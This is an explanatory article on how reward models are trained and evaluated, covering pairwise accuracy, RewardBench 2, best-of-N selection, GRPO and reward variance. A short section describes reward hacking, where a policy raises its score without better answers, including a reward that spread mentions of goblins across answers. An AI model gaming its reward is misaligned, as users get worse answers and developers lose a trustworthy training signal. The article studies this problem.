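# Measuring the discriminative ability and specificity of reward models

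## How reward models score answers and how training uses the scores

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number called the score. The score is a proxy for the answer's true quality, which nobody observes directly. Developers need reward models because most of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. A short script can check the result of an arithmetic problem, but not whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. So developers collect judgements of answers, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make InstructGPT in 2022.

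Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt, and training changes the probabilities.

### From preference pairs to scores

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking the latest sources, and the user prefers that answer. The Ramaphosa answer is called "chosen" and the Zuma answer "rejected".

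To get from labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and the left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The predicted chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3.

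To build the reward model, developers start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $\log(1 + e^{r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})})$ over all pairs. The term for each pair shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, but it never reaches zero, so every pair always pushes the model towards a wider gap.

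The resulting scores are continuous, so two different answers almost never get the same score. As Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discretizing Reward Models*, the scores therefore put all the answers to a prompt in a strict order.

The scores also have no natural zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding to every score an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change any predicted preference. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily worse than one that scores 5 on another.

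If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. The gap therefore measures agreement among judges rather than quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) models each answer as having a fixed value, to which each annotator adds a personal bias before picking whichever answer comes out higher. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the differences in bias have a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. The spread of the biases sets the scale of the fitted scores, so the same difference in quality produces a large gap when annotators are consistent and a small one when they are erratic.

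Published reward models score answers on very different scales. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", Viswanathan and colleagues list scores from two public reward models. Skywork V1 gives the correct answer, Novak Djokovic, −1.3 and the incorrect answer, Martina Hingis, −21.9. ArmoRM gives the same answers 0.084 and 0.031.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of an "equally good" outcome among the Bradley-Terry model's limitations. The model can still express indifference, since equal scores predict an even split, and if a hundred judges split evenly over two answers, training would bring their scores closer together. But Sun and colleagues observe that in reward modelling an answer typically enters only one comparison. When two answers are equally good, the single label is random, and training pushes their scores apart in whichever direction the label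 favours.

Some developers leave out pairs of answers that are rated about equally good. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs. Another language model judged each pair four times, and the developers kept only pairs whose average score difference exceeded 1. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also means that the reward model never trained on pairs that the labelling model had scored as nearly equal.

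Developers can also prompt an existing language model to judge answers, without training it on preference pairs. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these judges with trained reward models. A trained reward model learns from very large numbers of human judgements, including their quirks, such as a preference for flattery, and nobody can easily tell what it rewards. A prompted judge uses a rubric, a written list of criteria that people can read and edit but have checked against only a small set of human preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges alongside trained reward models, prompting the judges either to pick the best of four answers, which doesn't give each answer a score, or to rate each answer separately, which does.

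### Pairwise accuracy

The usual grade for a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it orders as the labels do. Writing $q$ for true quality, the definition that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give for a prompt $x$ is

$$\text{acc} = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(q(x,y)-q(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

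In words, this is the fraction of answer pairs from some collection $\mathcal{D}$ in which the score gap and the quality gap have the same sign. Random guessing scores 50% when every pair has a better answer. RewardBench 2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly compares one chosen answer with three rejected ones, which lowers the score from guessing to 25% and leaves more room to tell strong reward models apart.

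Accuracy counts only the sign of the gap between two scores, so a correct gap of 0.01 counts as much as a correct gap of 10. The same reward model can also do well on one collection of pairs and badly on another, so a benchmark result applies to training only to the extent that the benchmark's answers resemble the policy's.

When neither answer in a pair is better, the quality gap has sign 0, and under the definition the reward model gets credit only if its two scores are exactly equal, which continuous scores almost never are. This case seldom comes up in practice because, as Viswanathan and colleagues complain, evaluations typically assume that one answer is better than the rest. RewardBench 2 is a partial exception, since 102 of its 1,865 prompts have several equally valid answers.

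### Picking the best answer

The simplest use of a score involves no training at all. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one on top:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, so any change to the scores that keeps their order, such as doubling or compressing them, leaves the choice the same. For this reason, Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, which is clearly correct for best-of-N.

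### Training on the score

Training uses the numerical values of the scores. In policy-gradient methods, which include most RLHF algorithms, the policy writes some answers and the reward model scores them. Because the scores have no meaningful zero, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from each one to get the answer's advantage. It then adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages in either direction produce larger changes.

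Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and lets the group supply its own baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

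Suppose a group has four answers with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The algorithm discourages the two weakest answers, strongly reinforces the best, and neither discourages nor reinforces the second-best. When a reward model scores only finished answers, every word in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Real groups are larger. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question, and DeepSeek-R1 used 16. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability.

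The scores' lack of a fixed zero or unit doesn't matter under this formula, because adding 100 to every score in the group, or multiplying them all by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. Only the relative spacing of the scores matters. The division also enlarges gaps that were tiny. When every answer in a group gets the same score, every deviation from the mean is zero, so the scores give the model nothing to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the answers were wrong.

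Left to itself, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from where it began, into answers unlike any that the reward model saw in its own training. Most versions of RLHF therefore subtract a penalty, so that the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers is from the reference policy's. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference policy would rarely write. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

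Developers differ in how strongly they penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model. DeepSeekMath set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) dropped the penalty so that the policy could explore more freely.

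The ideal policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so the gap between two answers' scores determines how much their relative probability changes. Wang and colleagues consider two very good answers, one that judges prefer to some reference answer 99% of the time and another that they prefer to it 99.9% of the time. If the reference answer is already decent, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two. Yet with $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy raises the probability of the 99.9% answer relative to the other about tenfold. Wang and colleagues also think it unlikely that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

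### Reward hacking

Since the score is only a stand-in for quality, a policy can raise its score without improving its answers. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. The company had trained its models to take on a "Nerdy" personality for users who chose it, using a reward meant to encourage a playful style. The reward unintentionally favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The pattern also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied.

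Any reward model overrates some answers, and a search for high scores will tend to find them. Best-of-N has the same weakness, and Liu and colleagues warn that a larger $N$ can make it worse, because more samples give more chances of including an overrated answer. Guo and colleagues found that training longer on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, so they used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training.

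### What a correct ranking leaves open

A second reward model might give the same four answers scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Both models rank the answers identically, so they have the same pairwise accuracy on this group and pick the same winner in best-of-N, but training with them produces different policies. Under the second model, the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training reinforces the runner-up, which had an advantage of zero under the first. We therefore can't tell from pairwise accuracy which model provides the better training signal.

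If the top two answers are equally good, as "red" and "green" are when someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, both reward models still push the policy towards one of them for reasons unrelated to quality. A benchmark made up only of chosen and rejected answers has no pair that would reveal this. Viswanathan and colleagues propose to measure discriminative ability, which is whether a better answer scores higher, separately from specificity, which is whether equally good answers score about the same. Researchers disagree about whether a reward model must get the spacing of scores right as well as their order, and about whether scoring equally good answers differently does any harm.

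## The case for ranking accuracy

The simplest position in this dispute is that accuracy is the right measure and only the tests need work. If a reward model scores a worse answer above a better one, training pushes the policy toward the worse answer, and changing the gap between the scores without reversing their order can't fix that. Even Razin and colleagues, who criticise accuracy as a yardstick, accept that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking. On this view, when a benchmark fails to predict training results, its answer pairs were probably too easy or too familiar, and the remedy is a harder and more varied test of accuracy.

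### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first version of *RewardBench* in March 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. The benchmark measures pairwise accuracy on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The accompanying paper, also called *RewardBench*, describes pairs in which the rejected answer has a subtle but checkable flaw, such as a bug or a false statement.

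Reward models soon had little room left to improve on RewardBench. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, notes that a release from the Skywork team raised the best score from 95.1% to 97.8%. An earlier Skywork training set also overlapped with the benchmark, apparently by accident, so high scores could come partly from training on test data.

Malik and colleagues presented the successor, RewardBench 2, at the ICLR conference in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots. The developers also checked the prompts against twenty widely used evaluations of language models and found no overlap. The six domains, all but the last built on sets of four answers, differ in what makes an answer wrong:

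| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | They are off-topic or answer a slightly different question |
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the model should decline |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break an explicit constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
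| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect, while several other answers are correct |

Malik and colleagues labeled the answers carefully. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which answer was accurate, which eliminated around 30% of the items. For precise instruction following, a program checked the constraint, and all four answers came from the same language model to limit differences in general quality. People checked every math item by hand. The developers also left out kinds of safety prompts on which reasonable users disagree. These choices make the labels more trustworthy, but they also limit the benchmark, apart from the ties, to cases with a definite right answer. It therefore provides little evidence of how well a reward model ranks answers when the choice is a matter of judgment, as with two decent letters of condolence.

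RewardBench 2's final score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is the top reward model in the published ranking, whose newest entries date from 2025. It scores 84.1 overall, with 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a prompted judge, scores 12 points higher than it on math and 18 points lower on focus. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database of benchmark results, has RewardBench 2 results for 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

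Researchers still build on this design. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can rank answers by one particular user's preferences, and the best model scores below 76% in every domain. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to test prompted judges but leaves out the ties, because they don't fit a test in which the judge picks one best answer.

### Do the scores predict results?

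Developers consult a benchmark to avoid trying out every reward model. Malik and colleagues therefore checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model performs in practice.

The researchers began with best-of-N sampling. A small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard evaluations covering mathematics, coding, factual recall, instruction following, reasoning and chat. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the researchers graded only the top-scoring one. The reward models' average results correlated strongly with their RewardBench 2 scores, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.87 (1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation). Scores in RewardBench 2's math domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

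The researchers deliberately chose a weak language model. With stronger models, more of the 16 answers were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less and the signal weakened. The 0.87 therefore applies where answers vary a good deal in quality, which is also where good ranking helps most.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained on the same preference data with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model, averaged 60.3. The results after PPO depended heavily on where the reward model came from:

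| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own lineage, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 weak ones from the same lineage | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the same lineage, with other training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

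The benchmark identifies bad reward models. The three weak ones, which the researchers deliberately trained on reversed labels, produced poor policies, and the worst did real damage. But among the nine in the top row, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points with no visible effect on the trained policy, and the best policy overall came from a reward model that scored only 55.5.

This plateau may have occurred because accuracy stops mattering once it is good enough. Alternatively, the policy or the preference data may have capped performance at around 60, whatever the reward model. DPO reached the same level, which gives some support to the second explanation.

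The bottom row is harder for defenders of accuracy to explain. These three reward models have the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16, yet training with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the top row. The mismatch between reward model and policy was not large, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model and differ in their later training. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty and saw the same gap. They also found that other accuracy benchmarks, including the first RewardBench, would have misled a developer in the same way.

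Three reward models and one policy are weak evidence for a general rule, and the experiment does not explain why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues also found, in a separate result, that reward models tend to rank answers from the language model they were built on slightly higher. This suggests that a reward model's origins affect its scores, but nobody has shown that this effect caused the drop.

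Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. For best-of-N, they think developers can use the benchmark to choose a finished reward model. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, told VentureBeat that the same applies to filtering data. For PPO and similar methods, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's lineage and prompts, instead of downloading the model.

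### Why order is enough for best-of-N but not for training

There is a mathematical reason for the split between the two experiments. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Suppose the policy has written $N$ answers. If the reward model ranks every pair correctly, then the answer with the highest score, $y^*$, is also an answer with the highest true quality:

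$$q(x, y^*) = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} q(x, y_i)$$

No other reward model can pick a better answer from those $N$ answers, because the set doesn't contain one. This holds for every set of answers the policy might write, so it also holds on average.

The proof assumes perfect accuracy, which no real reward model has. Below 100%, whether a model picks the best answer depends on which pairs it ranks wrongly. Four answers of different quality form six pairs. If one reward model swaps the two best answers and another swaps the two worst, both get five of the six pairs right, but only the second picks the best answer. The strong correlation in the best-of-16 experiment is therefore an empirical finding about existing reward models, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

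The proof also doesn't carry over to policy-gradient training, which uses the gaps between scores as well as their order. For example, a policy might nearly always write one of three answers, which a reward model scores 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the right order. If the algorithm doesn't rescale these scores, the advantages are tiny and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which true quality rises arbitrarily slowly, because its scores barely differ across the answers the policy is likely to write (low reward variance).

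They pair this with an almost completely inaccurate reward model that trains the same policy much faster. It scores one very good answer far above all the others and ranks everything else backwards. With $M$ possible answers, it correctly ranks at most the $M-1$ pairs that include the good answer, out of $M(M-1)/2$ in total, so its accuracy is at most $2/M$, which is close to zero for large $M$. Training still moves probability quickly to the good answer, and the policy improves.

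This second reward model is a mathematical device that nobody should want to build. The training time it needs grows in inverse proportion to the policy's initial probability of giving the good answer, which can be tiny for a long text. The proof also assumes exact gradients, where real training relies on samples, and an idealised policy in which training can adjust the probability of each complete answer separately. Razin and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming accurate reward models train policies badly. Their more general version of the theorem shows that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy efficiently and others do not, so a developer cannot tell from accuracy alone which kind they have.

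### Choosing better pairs

Other researchers have kept accuracy as the measure and changed the answers that a reward model must compare. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, started from the observation that alignment methods need a reward model to pick out the best answer, which is more than winning isolated comparisons. Their benchmark covers 49 scenarios, 37 to do with helpfulness and 12 with harmlessness. It contains ordinary pairs, but also lists with one winner and at least two losers, and a reward model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser:

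$$\text{best-of-N accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} g(w_i, l_{ij})$$

Here $M$ is the number of lists, $w_i$ is the winner of list $i$, $l_{ij}$ is one of its $P_i$ losers, and $g$ is 1 if the winner scores higher and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the product zero.

Scores average 17.5 points lower on the lists than on the pairs. Much of that drop is expected because a reward model must win every comparison in a list to pass it. A model that won each comparison independently 80% of the time would pass only 51% of lists with three losing responses. But the lists also separate models that score similarly on the pairs. On harmlessness, Starling-RM-34B leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 3 points on the pairs (79.5% to 76.4%) and by almost 16 on the lists (67.4% to 51.8%).

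To check the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five answers on other evaluations. Ranking the models by their scores on the benchmark's lists generally matched the results better than ranking them by their scores on its pairs, and the first RewardBench's ranking matched poorly. They did not test PPO, which they considered too slow and unstable, so their evidence supports the lists only for best-of-N, where the case for accuracy was already strongest. The labels are also a weakness because they come from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators on only 75.4% of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of sampled harmlessness pairs.

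Developers can easily overfit to any fixed public test, even unintentionally. Zhilin Wang checked for this in JudgeBench, another public benchmark, whose knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times. Wang removed the instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the answers. This should not affect which answer is correct, but the accuracy of one Skywork reward model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four related models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The test used only 154 questions, and Wang does not regard it as proof, but the model seems to have learned the benchmark's format.

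Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, avoid a fixed test altogether. They generate new answers, let the reward models score them, and collect labels only for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they measure the disagreement between models $A$ and $B$ over answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ as

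$$\big|\,[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)]\,\big|$$

If reward model $A$ scores the first answer 0.6 above the second, and $B$ scores the second 0.3 above the first, their disagreement is 0.9. Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five answers each. For each of the 45 possible matches between models, they kept the ten pairs of answers on which the two models disagreed most. This left 450 pairs to label instead of 10,000. A reward model won a point when it agreed with the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, about which answer was better and its opponent did not. A Bradley-Terry model then converted the points into a ranking.

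The ranking looks very different from that of RewardBench 2. Seven of the ten reward models also appear in the RewardBench 2 ranking that Malik and colleagues published:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
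| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |

The top model on RewardBench 2 ranks last of the ten, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks first. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that static benchmarks overestimate how well some reward models handle unfamiliar material.

When two reward models rank a pair in opposite orders, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so agreement on such pairs must average 50% across the models, however good they are. The ten models average 49.9%. A score of 24.9% means that a model usually disagreed with the judge on the pairs where it differed most from these particular models, not that it gets three-quarters of ordinary pairs wrong. The selection rule also depends on the size of the score gaps. If one model's rescaled scores are bunched together, the most disputed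 pairs will mostly be those where the other model's gap is largest, so the comparison tests the other model's most extreme scores.

The ranking is fairly robust. It changed little over five runs with different prompts and answers, whereas choosing the pairs at random gave much noisier results. On a sample of 200 disputed pairs, three language models agreed with one another at least 94.5% of the time, and each agreed with the majority of three human researchers at least 92.5% of the time.

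Some of the disputes are less clear-cut than these figures suggest. One prompt asks what will happen if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth popularised by a 1958 Disney film. A Skywork reward model scored the shorter answer higher, while the judge, which had to pick a winner, chose the longer one. Luo and colleagues count this as a bias towards short answers, but a reader could reasonably consider the two answers equally good.

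The two repaired tests also disagree with each other. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the clear winner on disputed pairs, came 14th of 19 on RMB, behind two of the models it beat in the competition. Luo and colleagues did not check their ranking against best-of-N results or trained policies, so a developer choosing between these reward models still doesn't know which ranking to trust.

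## The case for widely spread scores

A reward model can rank answers correctly but score them so close together that the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model must also clearly separate the scores of answers the policy is likely to write. They measure this separation with reward variance.

### Reward variance

For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, the reward variance is

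$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\,\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. The first expression is the usual definition of a variance. The second is equal to it: sample two answers independently, square the gap between their scores, average over many such draws, and halve the result. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, and variance only on its size.

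If a policy writes four answers equally often and a reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6, the variance is 3.5. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would rank the answers in the same order, but the variance would be only 1.25. The variance also depends on the policy. If the policy wrote the answer that scores 6 only once in a thousand times, and the other three equally often, the variance of the first set of scores would fall to about 0.68.

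Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten multiplies their variance by a hundred, so the raw variances of different models are not comparable. Razin and colleagues put the models on a common scale by sampling ten answers to each of 500 prompts and dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 answers. After this step, a model's average per-prompt variance is roughly the share of its total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy choose among answers.

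### Three theorems

The first theorem sets a speed limit on training. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the policy's average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy at the start. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average runs over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer, and how sharply the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The limit applies to any measure of reward, so a reward model with low variance also delays gains in true quality.

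The gradient almost vanishes when all the likely answers score about the same. An answer with a very different score doesn't help if the policy rarely produces it. Razin and colleagues also prove that the higher derivatives shrink along with the variance of the scores, so the gradient can't grow quickly once the policy begins to move. They concede that the network could in theory escape this limit by becoming much more sensitive to its parameters during training, but they found no sign of this in their experiments.

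The limit is loose, since cutting the variance to an eighth only doubles the minimum training time. Low variance guarantees slow training, but training can also be slow when variance is high.

The second theorem is the result that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily slowly. To build such a model, take the correct ranking and squeeze all the scores into the interval between 0 and $1/T$, for some large number $T$. The order survives, but the variance is now at most $1/T^2$. For the idealised policy that the proof assumes,

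$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; 2\,|S|\,\big(1-e^{-\gamma/2}\big)\cdot T$$

where $|S|$ is the number of training prompts. Since $T$ can be as large as one likes, so can the training time.

The third theorem is about the match between reward model and policy. Suppose a prompt has two very good answers, A and B. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, while another does the same for B. A policy that writes A 20% of the time and B once in a million times gets a variance of 0.64 from the first model and 0.000004 from the second. It will learn quickly from the first and barely at all from the second, and a policy with the opposite habits will do the reverse. In general, if the policy gives the favoured answer a probability of at most $1/T^2$, the training time is at least

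$$\frac{|S|}{\sqrt{2}}\,\big(1-e^{-\gamma/2}\big)\cdot T$$

With the matching reward model and a weak enough KL penalty, the time stays below a bound that doesn't depend on $T$. The theorem compares two policies that start with the same average true quality.

No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy. The lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found is a practical example of rankings depending on the policy, though variance is only one possible cause of the effect.

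### Five trained reward models and a flattened one

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. They used scores from ArmoRM, a stronger public reward model, as a proxy for true quality. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with answers from other language models. They used 80% of the data to train reward models and the other 8,284 prompts to train Pythia.

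They trained five reward models on answer pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The policy itself had written the answers to 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, depending on the model, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's own scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This flattened model ranks all answers correctly, but on those prompts its scores for different answers are almost identical.

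The table gives each model's variance, its on-policy accuracy (measured on the policy's own answers) and its off-policy accuracy (measured on UltraFeedback's answers):

| Reward model | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
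| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that computes an answer's advantage as its score minus the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. They sampled two answers per prompt, so each answer's advantage was its score minus the other's. The average squared advantage is then twice the reward variance, so variance directly controls the strength of the training signal in this setting.

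True quality rose much more slowly with the flattened model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model even improved true quality faster than ArmoRM's scores did, although those scores defined true quality. ArmoRM's low variance may explain this, since only about a quarter of the spread in its scores is between answers to the same prompt.

Razin and colleagues then correlated the properties of the reward models with the gains after one epoch, which covered half of the training prompts. The Pearson coefficients were:

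| Property of the reward model | Gain in the score used for training | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The combined measure, which averages the variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers, predicts true quality best. This fits the view that a reward model needs variance to move the policy and accuracy to move it in the right direction.

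These coefficients come from only six reward models, one of which was deliberately given a low variance. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models in the same order, so their results can't separate the two effects. The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the sixth model, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. The experiment confirms that a policy trains slowly with an accurate reward model whose variance is low, but it is weak evidence that variance matters more than on-policy accuracy among the reward models developers train in practice.

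The repeat experiments, all with the smaller Pythia-1B, point the same way but less strongly:

| Setting | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, other reward scaling | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, other stand-in for true quality | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

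All the figures are correlations with the gain in true quality. In the last setting, the five trained models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, while their on-policy accuracy ranged from 56.7% to 70.2%. Neither property predicted the gain well. Razin and colleagues attribute the weak correlation for variance to how little the variances differed. This is plausible, but it also means that variance may not help a developer choose between reward models that all have high variance.

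### Accuracy on whose answers?

The five trained models also show that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. The one trained without any of the policy's answers had the highest off-policy accuracy (76.2%) and the lowest on-policy accuracy (58.7%). When the policy is being trained, the reward model scores only the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

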